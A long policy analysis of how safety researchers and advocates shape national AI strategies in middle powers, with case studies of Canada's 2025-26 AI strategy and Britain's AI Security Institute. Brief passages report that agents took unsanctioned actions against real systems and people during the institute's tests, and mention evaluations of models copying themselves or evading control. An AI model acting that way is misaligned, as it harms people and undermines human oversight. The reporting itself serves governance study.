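# How safety-focused researchers and advocates influence national AI strategies in middle-power countries

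## Middle powers, national AI strategies and the people who press for safety

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Every other government has to decide how to handle a technology that comes mostly from abroad. Dozens have adopted a national AI strategy, meaning a published plan for AI and the budgets, institutions and laws that carry it out. Analysts call the more influential countries outside the United States and China middle powers.

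Scientists, officials, think tanks, campaign groups and donors who worry about severe harm from advanced AI try to shape national AI strategies. These harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and systems that people can no longer correct or shut down. In the strict sense, these people and groups have influence when a government makes a decision that it would not have made, or would have made later, without their effort. A meeting with a minister does not show such influence, and a sympathetic paragraph in a strategy may not either.

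### What counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is, and writers on AI use the term in both a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it means rich countries. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* defines them as advanced economies with no strong independent standing in AI, and offers the G20 minus the United States and China as a rough proxy. The usual examples are Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe (AI Frontiers, *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*), or Japan, South Korea and Europe (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) gives a reason for the lower cutoff, which is that these countries have working economies and bureaucracies for AI to transform.

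The broad usage starts from a country's position in the AI economy and ignores its wealth. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, count any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some hold, through its market, its regional influence or its rule-making, over how companies deploy models. They define a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold they take from a Californian statute. France and Canada stay on the list because Mistral AI and Cohere, their best-known model developers, fall below it on outside estimates. Their complaint about the narrow usage is that it leaves out countries whose rules matter. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers among the jurisdictions they examined, and Brazil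 and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. (Brazil belongs to the G20, so Leicht's proxy would let it in even though "advanced economies" would not.)

The definition of a middle power affects which opportunities for advocacy an observer notices. Someone who looks only at the rich countries will mostly find governments worried about access to American models and about falling behind, and may conclude that trying to legislate on AI safety is hopeless outside the EU. A broader list that includes Kenya, Nigeria and Chile adds countries with draft laws that advocates could still influence, and a donor using the narrow list would have no reason to look there. The broader list also makes it easier to judge whether advocacy made a difference, because it provides more countries to compare, including some where few advocates were active.

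The G20 and the mapping's twenty jurisdictions include the Netherlands only through the European Union, even though it is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to produce advanced processors. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) comes closer by describing middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence how others develop, deploy and govern AI. Adding supply chains to the broad usage gives a workable definition of a middle power as a country or bloc, other than the United States and China, with enough market, supply-chain, diplomatic or regulatory weight to affect how AI is built or used.

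### How a government makes an AI strategy

In principle, a national AI strategy moves from agenda-setting through drafting, consultation, cabinet approval and budgeting to implementation. Different people control the text at each stage, so one group can accept a proposal and the next can reject it.

Ministers and their political advisers set the agenda. They decide that AI needs a plan and whether to treat it as a problem of industry, security or public services. Outsiders have considerable room to influence the strategy at this stage because nothing has been drafted. The Dutch foreign ministry, for instance, commissioned research from the Clingendael Institute, a think tank in The Hague, before launching a strategy for AI diplomacy. In *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy*, Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes (2026) compared the approaches of Britain, Denmark, France and Singapore, and advised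 the ministry to build on Dutch interests and niches rather than simply copy a neighbour. Such research can determine which options officials know about before anyone debates them.

Civil servants in a lead ministry then write the draft, though a task force or advisory panel sometimes takes over the writing for a while. Which ministry leads makes a difference. In Britain, the science and technology department published the government's main AI plan in January 2025 and also houses the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, so the officials promoting growth and the people studying the risks work under one minister. Heijmans and colleagues report that France has spread its AI mandates across existing bodies. An advocate there can approach several of them, but none can settle the matter alone.

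During consultation, the ministry invites comments and its officials decide which to keep. *Interest Groups and Public Policy* (Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin, 1994), a study of British policymaking, distinguishes consultation from bargaining and negotiation. Many groups get to comment, but relatively few have the privileged status that makes officials want to reach an agreement with them.

When a strategy goes to cabinet for approval, the ministries of finance, trade, defence and foreign affairs can each ask for a line to be removed, usually in private. A safety commitment that annoys an ally or a large investor is vulnerable at this stage. The budget is decided next. The finance ministry has the most influence over it, and parliament holds the formal vote. The European Union's plan for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, shows how much a budget can differ from an announcement.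 In February 2025 the plan aimed for 20 billion euros for these centres. The tender that the European Commission opened in July 2026 offered up to 10 billion euros of public money, about half of it from the EU, and the Commission hoped to attract private investors for the rest. Brookings concludes that the public commitment had shrunk over eighteen months.

During implementation, agencies and regulators take over the drafting. The legislature joins them where the plan needs a binding rule, meaning a legal duty that someone can enforce rather than guidance or a voluntary promise. Plans often stop short of binding rules. Britain, for example, has put several draft bills on hold, including one to create a central AI Authority. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on control over AI, offers a useful rule for reading the official record: an announcement establishes that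 a body has a mandate, but only evidence from its operation shows what it does.

Few governments follow these steps in order. According to a teaching text from the University of Saskatchewan, a policy may begin with a ready-made solution that still needs a problem, or with a new minister's wish to leave a mark. This gives outsiders more chances to influence policy than the official sequence suggests, but it also makes it harder to trace where a decision came from.

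### Who presses for safety, and for what

Academic scientists supply the claims about risk that everyone else draws on. Their main joint statement is the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Schwab and colleagues base their account of what it would mean to lose control of an AI system on this report. These scientists mostly ask governments to understand the evidence and to pay for more of it.

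Government testers have privileged access to models and to ministers. In July 2026 the British institute reported nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during its tests. Its staff are officials and do not campaign, but a result like that can do more to bring a problem to a minister's attention than a year of open letters. They also blur the line between advocates and the government they try to influence, since a safety-minded official who persuades a colleague belongs to both groups.

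Think tanks turn concerns about AI into legal provisions. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, was reviewing definitions of general-purpose AI in 2022, before the European Union had legislated on it. One of its staff also co-wrote the twenty-jurisdiction mapping, whose other authors worked through a taskforce at Arcadia Impact. The case for treating Kenya or Chile as consequential may well be right, but it therefore comes from people who work on influencing such governments and have an interest in making it.

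Campaign groups try to persuade politicians and the public, and tend to want stronger measures. Some back red lines, meaning bans on AI uses or behaviours that, in the words of one international appeal, are "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Others, such as the UK-based group ControlAI, want governments to prohibit superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many of these groups receive money from funders who rarely appear in the public record of a decision, though their grants help determine which demands have full-time staff working on them.

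Advocates' demands run roughly from mild to strong. The mildest is evaluation capacity, a government's own ability to test models. Then come duties to report serious incidents, legal duties on developers to submit to testing, red lines, and finally a ban on superintelligence. Mild demands are easier to win because they cost governments little and offend few companies. Advocates also find it harder to take credit for meeting them, because a government might well have wanted a testing laboratory anyway. People disagree about whether the stronger demands make sense in middle powers at all. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of his later essays, Leicht thinks that middle-power regulation of frontier development was always marginal and has become counterproductive, and that the practical work lies in governing deployment, the use of AI in the economy and public services. On that view,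 a new duty on model developers in Canada or South Korea could count as a loss.

### Windows, experts, insiders and outsiders

Political scientists have studied this kind of persuasion for decades, mostly in other fields. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (2013), first published in 1984, gives the best-known account of why a proposal can sit unused for years and then pass in weeks. It describes three streams that run through a political system more or less independently, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes them. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and check whether they are feasible. The politics stream consists of elections and other changes in the political environment. A policy window opens when the three meet, so that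 a problem has attention, a workable answer exists and policymakers have both a motive and an opportunity to choose it.

Attention to a problem usually fades before anyone can write a good proposal, so the proposal has to exist beforehand. Kingdon wrote that policy entrepreneurs, the people who push an idea, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). Most policy windows still close before anyone uses them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016). A crisis passes, a key official changes jobs, or no single alternative emerges. An open window is also only one of nine conditions in a campaign checklist that Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows* reproduces. The others include champions inside government and an institution able to carry out the decision.

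The size of a country may affect how much advocates can achieve. Drawing on a wide range of case studies, Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, compares entrepreneurs in large political systems to surfers, who can use a wave but not create one. In small systems, he argues, they have some power to influence the problem, policy and politics streams in Kingdon's framework. If that carries over to AI, a few capable people could achieve more in New Zealand or Singapore than in the United States. Cairney also complains that most scholars apply Kingdon's framework superficially, without connecting the metaphor to their results. The same criticism applies to advocates, because almost any success can look in hindsight like a window of opportunity that someone used skilfully.

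In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Peter Haas (1992) described the experts officials turn to when they do not understand a problem. He called them an epistemic community, meaning a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging what counts as knowledge, and a common policy project. They begin to gain influence when officials are uncertain, often after a shock, and ask them for an interpretation. The interpretation they give frames the problem and rules out some of the options. If members then take up posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view of the problem can outlast the crisis.

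Haas argued that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would not. In the politics of whaling, for example, the whale scientists formed an epistemic community, while the industry's managers and the environmental lobby did not. AI safety only partly fits this definition. Its scientists and testers share methods and publish findings that others can examine, but experts still dispute how likely a loss of control is and how soon it might come. Haas put groups that have common interests but a disputed knowledge base in the same category as social movements. By his test, a campaign for a ban on superintelligence belongs in that category, whether or not its supporters are right. An epistemic community can also include people without doctorates in computer science. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic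 Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticised later research for looking almost exclusively at scientists, although Haas's definition allowed for any profession with a strong claim to valued knowledge.

Groups also differ in how close they are to officials. Wyn Grant, a British political scientist, distinguished insider groups, which government routinely consults, from outsider groups, which lack that standing or do not want it. *Policy networks and the distinction between insider and outsider* traces the idea to his work of 1978. A group can choose to behave like an insider, but only the government can give it insider status. In *Pressure Politics* (2004), Grant found that changes in British politics had exposed the distinction to new criticism but that it still held to some extent, with traditional insiders keeping certain advantages even as formal consultation grew more open. In *Pressure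 Groups* (2005), he explored the argument that outsiders can set the political agenda, and noted growing cooperation between the National Farmers Union, an established insider, and the protest group Farmers for Action.

A similar division of labour could arise in AI policy. A campaign demanding a ban can make a think tank's proposal for a modest testing regime look like a sensible compromise, or it can persuade officials that everyone who talks about AI risk is an extremist. If the campaign helps, the think tank's wording ends up in the strategy, but nothing in the text shows that the campaign made it acceptable.

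### A ladder of influence

Advocates, donors and journalists use "influence" to describe quite different outcomes. It helps to rank these outcomes by how much the government has committed and how hard it would be for it to back out. The right-hand columns of the table list what, other than the advocates, might have produced each outcome and what an investigator would check.

| Rung | What happens | What could explain it without the advocates | What to check |
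|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Officials meet a group or appoint its people to a panel | Officials hear all sides, or want to appear to | What officials did differently afterwards |
| Endorsement | A politician or ministry publicly backs the group's position | The politician already held the view, or the statement costs nothing | Earlier speeches and votes by the same person |
| Adopted wording | The group's language or proposal appears in an official text | Both borrowed from a third source, such as an EU law or a G7 text | Dated drafts from before and after the group's submission |
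| Money | The government funds a body or programme that the group sought | The ministry wanted it for industrial or security reasons | Budget requests, and similar countries that had no such campaign |
| Binding rule | An enforceable legal duty comes into force | A scandal, a trade deal or a higher court would have forced it | The legislative record, including what opponents removed |

An outcome's place on the ladder does not show how much credit a group deserves for it. A group can usually prove that it obtained a meeting, because it asked for one and the diary records it. A binding rule matters far more, but credit for it is harder to assign because ministers, drafters and companies that preferred a clear duty to a vague one can all contribute, as can a scandal. The rungs need not come in order. A government may fund a testing body without endorsing the people who proposed it, or create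 a legal duty without funding its enforcement. Leicht warns that on the middle rungs, governments announce "AI strategy units" without giving AI enough priority to lead to action.

Each rung needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what the government would have done without the advocates. Haas and his contributors looked for one by comparing policymakers' beliefs and behaviour in one country over time, and in countries with and without an active expert community. They then weighed the result against ordinary political explanations. The same method can be used for AI, but it is harder to apply because the large shocks reach every middle power at once. In June 2026 a US export-control directive told the American company Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its most advanced models, and the company, which could not check nationality in real time, suspended them for everyone until the controls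 were lifted. Any government that rewrote its plans that summer had a reason to do so whether or not a think tank had been briefing it. Governments also copy one another, as the Dutch commission to Clingendael illustrates, so a phrase that an advocate introduced in London may turn up in a country that no advocate has visited.

Experts' influence is also hard to judge because, as Haas observed, officials sometimes seek advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, and can use it to spread the blame if the policy goes wrong. The expert then has access, endorsement and probably some adopted wording, but has changed nothing. Haas added, however, that experts whom politicians call in for cover may end up steering the policy towards their own goals. Other influence is easy to overlook because it leaves no public trace. An adviser who talks a ministry out of cutting a testing budget has influenced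 a decision, but the accounts show only an unchanged budget.

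## Scientists on advisory bodies: the making of Canada's AI strategy

Governments often involve scientists in a national strategy by appointing them to an advisory body. A minister picks the experts, divides the subject into themes and sets a deadline for their recommendations. Officials condense the recommendations, usually together with replies to a public consultation, and the cabinet decides what to adopt and fund.

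Expert advice can be lost at every step in making a national strategy. If the minister appoints nobody who worries about a particular risk, or assigns the only person who does to a different theme, the risk may never come up. A short deadline favours proposals that somebody has already written. Officials who merge dozens of reports tend to keep what several experts agree on and drop the awkward specifics, and a cabinet can accept the aim of a recommendation while leaving out the binding part. Canada went through all these steps between September 2025 and June 2026. Because its government published both the experts' reports and the final strategy, outsiders can trace individual recommendations from one to the other.

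### A failed law and a new ministry

Canada first tried legislation, when an earlier Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022. The bill would have regulated "high-impact" systems, chiefly AI used in sensitive settings. *Canada's AI task force is split* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that technology companies objected, saying the rules should instead depend on how risky each application was. Yoshua Bengio, the Montréal computer scientist, urged a parliamentary committee in 2024 to put a law in place immediately, even an imperfect one. He wanted it to cover systems that could help people design weapons or dangerous cyberattacks, and systems that find ways to copy themselves against their programming, the radio station CKOM reported. Parliament had not passed the bill when the 2025 election campaign began.

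The government that won the election created an AI ministry in May 2025 and appointed Evan Solomon, a former journalist who had just entered Parliament, to lead it. He later suggested that he would not revive the bill in full.

Solomon inherited the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the previous government had launched in November 2024 with 50 million dollars. (All sums are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.) Part of that money pays for a programme at the research organisation CIFAR, which awarded several project teams 700,000 dollars each, according to York University. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that the institute would also put 1 million dollars into British research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

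The dates give only limited support to the idea that scientists' advice led to the institute. The Government of Canada set up its Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group after the institute's launch, and the strategy task force came later still, so neither body can have brought the institute about. Earlier advice from Canadian scientists may well have helped, but Britain and the United States already had such institutes, so a government that wanted to keep up with its allies had a model to copy.

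### Who held the safety brief

On 26 September 2025 Solomon announced an AI Strategy Task Force and what the Government of Canada (2025) called a 30-day national sprint. The official membership list, the Government of Canada's *AI Strategy Task Force*, divides 28 people among eight themes. Ten of them worked on adoption, commercialisation or the growth of Canadian companies. Four held the brief on safe AI and public trust:

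- Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo
- Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the Toronto model developer Cohere
- Taylor Owen, founding director of a research centre on media, technology and democracy
- Doyin Adeyemi, a student of law and business at the University of Toronto

None of the four led an organisation mainly concerned with severe harm from frontier AI. One task force member, Sam Ramadori, did, but he sat under the security theme. He was co-president of LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that Bengio had founded that June to build safer AI systems. Bengio was not on the task force.

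Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told CKOM that the membership was "skewed towards industry voices". BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada’s AI Task Force* describes an interview in which Solomon called it balanced in "all sorts of ways". For anyone worried about catastrophic risks, though, the 26 questions that the ministry put to the advisers and the public were probably a bigger obstacle than the membership. The three on safety were about how to build public trust, which standards would make AI products trustworthy, and how to engage citizens. A security question about "emerging" risks allowed for other concerns, but none of the 26 mentioned frontier models or loss of control.

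Advisers also had to decide what "safety" meant. In *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, Owen (2026) explained that his topic was so broad that he had concentrated on what he saw as core imperatives of democratic governance. That choice was defensible, and could be expected from a specialist in media and democracy, but it meant that one of the four safety reports dealt mostly with other harms.

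Solomon defended the short deadline as a cure for "pilot-itis" and "committee-itis", and promised a strategy before the end of 2025. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, points out that the ministry first expected task force members to consult their peers and report within a month, but that their reports came out only in early February. The public got no extension. The strategy did not appear until 4 June 2026, seven months after the public consultation closed, so the short deadline mainly rushed the advisers and the public.

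In October 2025 civil liberties groups, digital rights advocates and dozens of academics published an open letter against the process. They argued that it ignored known public concerns about AI's harms, including racism, surveillance and the erosion of labour rights. Some of them later organised their own "people's consultation". Hemmadi does not list loss of control among the harms the letter raised. Researchers worried about that risk had few seats on the official body, and they had no obvious place in the main protest either.

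### What the advisers recommended

The task force did not agree on whether Canada needed new rules. Adeyemi wanted to prohibit some uses of AI, such as real-time biometric surveillance and systems that judge guilt, and to create an equity commission with the power to audit. Wells proposed tiers of risk, with red lines against deploying systems whose risks are too severe and too poorly understood. She also wanted a human in the loop for AI agents doing critical work, and an independent regulator or ombudsman to monitor the government's own use of AI. Owen asked for a digital safety commission that could audit social platforms and consumer AI products, issue orders and impose penalties. He thought most of his proposals could go into two bills, on online harms and consumer privacy, that the previous Liberal government had drafted.

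Pineau preferred to rely on existing laws and have a new unit coordinate AI policy across departments. She proposed a shared taxonomy of risks, focused on observable, measurable ones that cause material harm. This would help with defamation or chatbots that encourage self-harm, but would leave little room for a severe loss of control, which nobody can measure until it happens. Pineau also urged the government to "aggressively tackle" negative public sentiment about AI, according to BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*.

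The recommendations closest to what AI safety groups usually ask for came from Shelly Bruce, a former head of Canada's signals intelligence agency, who covered security. She wanted companies that run large or widely used models to meet minimum security requirements, including independent assessments, and developers to be required to report critical incidents and near misses. She also suggested adding security to the safety institute's mandate and having Canada offer to host the next big international meeting on AI safety.

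Ramadori, by contrast, mainly recommended a coalition of middle powers that would pool money, computing and research, a public fund for AI with both civilian and military uses, and a few "moonshot bets" on local businesses, according to BetaKit's summary. He also wanted Canadian companies and public bodies to overhaul how they buy and adopt technology, a view that The Logic links to his earlier work selling an AI start-up's products to reluctant Canadian customers. So the main requests from the only representative of a frontier safety organisation concerned sovereign capacity and industry. He may have judged shrewdly what the minister wanted to hear, but he left Bruce to make most of the case for rules on the most capable models.

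By contrast, Daniel Debow, chair of the advocacy group Build Canada, told the government not to revive the failed act and to avoid new regulations. Benjamin Bergen, then president of a lobby group for growing technology companies, thought it was too late for Canadian rules to affect the development of the most advanced models and too early to regulate their future uses.

### From 348 pages to a summary

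The members delivered 32 reports totalling 348 pages. On 2 February 2026, the innovation ministry published a summary of these reports and the public consultation (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The consultation had more than 11,300 respondents, the most the ministry had ever received, according to the Government of Canada's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026).

Officials sorted all this material with language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Human reviewers checked the results, and the ministry wanted the models to categorize at least 90 per cent of responses correctly. The ministry also used the models' output in the summary, in places word for word. The BetaKit opinion piece *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* argued that the method would not stand up well to peer review and would damage the trust the strategy was supposed to build. A more basic problem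 is that the summary rarely gives the number of people who held a view, as BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* observed.

Under safe AI, the officials' summary of the task force's advice lists dashboards, trust labels, independent auditing, tiered risk assessments and public education. It omits Adeyemi's prohibitions, Wells's red lines and the proposed commissions. Bruce's proposed duty to report near misses appears only as "incident reporting frameworks" in a list of cybersecurity measures. The officials warned that the summary was not granular, and they made the full reports public. But a minister who read only the summary would not have learned that two of the four safety advisers wanted to rule out some uses of AI altogether.

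### What "AI for All" adopted

Most of the strategy is about getting Canadians to use AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. The government expects adoption to create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031 and to help add 3 per cent, or nearly 200 billion dollars, to GDP. It also targets up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people. It promises a public supercomputer by 2031 and is negotiating partnerships that could supply 850 megawatts of computing capacity by 2030. It adds 700 million dollars to help smaller companies pay for Canadian computing power. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) puts the programme spending at more than 2 billion dollars, some of it for measures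 the government had already announced.

The safety institute gets 50 million dollars to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models. The strategy gives the same amount to a programme for artists who work with AI, and fourteen times as much to the new computing subsidy. The institute also started with 50 million dollars in 2024. The government presents the latest funding as an expansion, so it is probably new money.

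The safety commitments contain little detail and no timetable. The strategy sets dates for its targets on jobs, business adoption and computing, but for none of the actions in its chapter on protecting Canadians. It does not specify which models the institute will evaluate or require developers to hand any over. The government will "proactively work with" frontier companies on cyber and national security threats, which leaves the companies free to decide how far to cooperate.

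The table compares the main recommendations on safety and regulation with the strategy. The last column lists reasons to doubt that the task force made the difference.

| Recommendation | Who made it | What the strategy contains | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend online safety law to AI products and chatbots, with a commission to enforce it | Owen; Adeyemi on chatbots | Online safety laws, including safe chatbots; no commission | The Liberals already had an online harms policy, on which Owen had advised |
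| Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and require human review of important automated decisions | Owen | Work on transparency and watermarking; human oversight of the government's own AI | Solomon had already promised a privacy bill |
| Prohibit some uses of AI | Adeyemi, Wells | Nothing | |
| Create an independent AI regulator or commission | Adeyemi, Wells | Nothing | |
| Require security measures and incident reports from companies that run large models | Bruce | A remark that incident reporting is useful; no duty | |
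| Add security to the safety institute's remit | Bruce | 50 million dollars for the institute; separate work with frontier companies on security | The institute already existed |
| Launch a trust label for AI products | Olivier Blais, a consultant on the adoption theme | A Canada Trusted AI Certification programme | Members of the public also asked for certification |
| Build a coalition of middle powers | Ramadori | Expansion of an alliance with Germany | Digital sovereignty was a government aim before the task force met |
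| Leave the failed act unrevived | Debow | No general AI law | Solomon was already reluctant |

Most of the advice that made it into the strategy was to spend money or to finish legislation that ministers were already planning. Nearly everything that would have restricted AI companies, or given an independent body power over them, was left out. The cabinet was not solely responsible, because the advisers were divided and the summary had already made the strongest proposals vaguer. Ministers could therefore choose the least restrictive option and still find expert support for it.

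The task force also had little influence on the strategy's structure. Before the advisers wrote anything, the ministry had named four aims for the consultation: faster adoption, bigger Canadian companies, sovereign infrastructure, and a combined aim of trust, skills and safety. Five of the strategy's six chapters cover the same ground. The sixth, on alliances, may have come from Ramadori's coalition. But Canada and Germany had announced a digital alliance in December 2025 and extended it to AI the following February, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Ramadori may have encouraged this or only recommended something that was already under way. Dated drafts could settle the question, but cabinets keep them confidential.

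According to the strategy, half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. The government presents this figure as part of a problem of low literacy and low trust, which holds back adoption. A safety researcher might have asked whether those Canadians' concern was justified, which could have led ministers to a different conclusion.

### Bengio and the money for LawZero

Bengio had far more success at getting his own research funded. He had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, founded the Mila institute in Montréal and chaired the International AI Safety Report. In 2023 he was the lead signatory of an open letter that asked companies to pause work on their most powerful models for six months, but they carried on. The Logic describes LawZero as his response to that failure. He began the work in spring 2024 and launched the organisation in June 2025.

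LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system without goals or a memory of its own. It would predict, explain and monitor the AI agents that other companies build. Donors reportedly gave an initial 30 million US dollars, and the Gates Foundation later made a large grant. In February 2026, at an event alongside an AI summit in New Delhi, Solomon disclosed that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, The Logic reported. Ottawa therefore decided in principle to back LawZero about four months before the strategy.

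On 16 September 2026 Canada and Germany announced a joint commitment of up to 300 million dollars to Yoshua Bengio's LawZero (LawZero, 2026). According to Riehl (2026), the organisation will hire more researchers, open a Berlin office and set up dedicated computing in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Even allowing for Germany's share, the sum is much larger than the 50 million dollars the strategy allocates to the public safety institute.

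The LawZero funding is the clearest Canadian case of a scientist's influence, since LawZero would not exist without Bengio. It is less clear what can be inferred from it about the government's view of AI risk, because a government that cared mainly about keeping a famous scientist and his computers in the country could have made the same decision. The strategy introduces LawZero next to Cohere in the chapter on "scaling Canadian champions", and does not mention it in the chapter on protecting Canadians. In the strategy, ministers call safe-by-design research a strategic asset that could become a world-leading solution if it is "scaled commercially". When the funding came, Solomon praised it for strengthening sovereign AI capacity and for ensuring that developers build the next generation of AI safely and "on Canadian terms".

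The money also complicates LawZero's position as an adviser. Its founders made it a non-profit partly to protect it from government pressure. Within about a year, its co-president had advised on the national strategy, the strategy had promoted it, and two governments had agreed to pay for its expansion. A country with few experts in a field often consults the people it funds. Even so, the arrangement gives officials and opponents reason to ask whether LawZero's advice to Ottawa is disinterested, and its staff reason to be careful about criticising their backers.

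Despite his standing, Bengio did not get the law he asked for in 2024. The legislation that ministers promise in "AI for All" deals with privacy, children, deepfakes and other online harms. It places no duties on the developers of systems that could copy themselves against instructions or help someone build a weapon. Even if Scientist AI works, it can serve as a check on companies' agents only if the companies install it, and nothing in the strategy would oblige them to.

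## Safety institutes inside government

Canada's advisers submitted their reports and returned to their jobs, leaving officials and ministers to decide what to keep. Britain hired people with similar concerns to work inside government, at the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, often before their public release, and briefs ministers on the results. The institute was the first of its kind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since set up something similar, often with British help.

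### From taskforce to institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute began as a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced the taskforce in April 2023, with an initial 100 million pounds and a brief that included British AI capability and adoption alongside safety. In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. Two months earlier, Hogarth had argued in the *Financial Times* that companies should slow their race towards what he called "God-like AI". Under him the group, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, concentrated on measuring the risks of the most capable models. Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park.

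Coleman and Lawrence, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, trace the design to Britain's pandemic Vaccine Taskforce, which had its own budget, fast approval from ministers and permission to take risks. The Vaccine Taskforce could also count doses, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much safer a testing body makes a country, so such a body is harder to defend when money is short.

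Sunak may have appointed Hogarth, an outsider, because he already wanted a safety body. By June he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and announced the summit, so the appointment does not prove that outsiders persuaded the government to act. The case that Hogarth and his recruits shaped what the taskforce became is stronger, because the original brief was loose enough that a different chair could have spent much of the money on a British language model.

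The new institute then had to hire researchers whom companies could recruit within a week. Civil service posts normally go to open competition, which takes far longer. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, can make exceptions, and its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how it did so. In 2024 officials argued that the institute had to work fast and needed skills that nobody else in government had. The Commission responded with "class approvals", in which it approved a type of role and a way of filling it, then let the institute hire within those limits. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. Once the institute had shown that it kept to the conditions and reported on its hires, the Commission let the department make more such appointments. It has since offered the method to other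 organisations.

Many of these jobs are temporary. A list from the Civil Service Commission (2025) includes a Head of Testing appointed for 24 months. Short contracts bring in people with recent experience of the companies' methods, though some will presumably want to work for those companies again. The AI Security Institute also pays salaries that are unusual for the civil service. Its *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offered £230,000 to £240,000 a year, while its *Director AISI* advertisement offered £100,000 to £162,500, so the head of research would earn at least £67,500 more than the director.

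### What the institute does

Until July 2026 the AI Security Institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its website then listed funding of 66 million pounds a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth over 1.5 billion pounds. The institute's senior researchers had come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Yoshua Bengio sat on its advisory board.

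The department has set aside 240 million pounds for the institute over the four years from April 2026, according to its annual report, DSIT (2026). That averages 60 million a year, slightly less than the earlier figure, but the institute may well get money from elsewhere too. The Budget in autumn 2026 provided another 500 million pounds for testing frontier AI, but that sum also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

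Companies give the institute access to their models under voluntary agreements, and it had tested more than 30 models by March 2026. Its staff study how much a model can help with a cyberattack and how easily users can get round its safeguards. They also examine whether a model can do AI research on its own, copy itself or evade attempts to control it. To run the tests, they built Inspect, a free software tool that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use.

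The institute gives ministers measurements of what AI models can do. For example, it measured the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024 and that most recent models had substantially exceeded the trend. That rate amounts to more than a fivefold increase in a year.

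Such results depend on how much a government spends on testing. A model often solves more problems when testers pay for more computing time, so a cheap test can make it look less dangerous than it is. The institute warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A country that opens an institute but gives it little computing power may therefore be falsely reassured.

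The institute gives its test results to the companies first. In a written answer in March 2026, the minister said that testing had identified many vulnerabilities in AI models (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is probably the institute's most direct effect on safety, but the effect is on companies and does not show that the institute has changed government policy.

The institute also publishes some of its findings, which can quickly become outdated. In December 2025 a government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, stated that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests. Seven months later the institute reported the nineteen incidents of agents acting without permission. Narayan told Parliament that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. The institute halted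 the relevant work, published an investigation and began tightening its own security. The incidents were awkward for a body that advises others on containing AI, but they also gave ministers an example of the problem within their own government.

### Access without legal power

The institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model without new legislation. Companies have cooperated so far because they get expert testing and good relations with an important government. In 2026 it became clear that Washington could also interrupt the arrangement.

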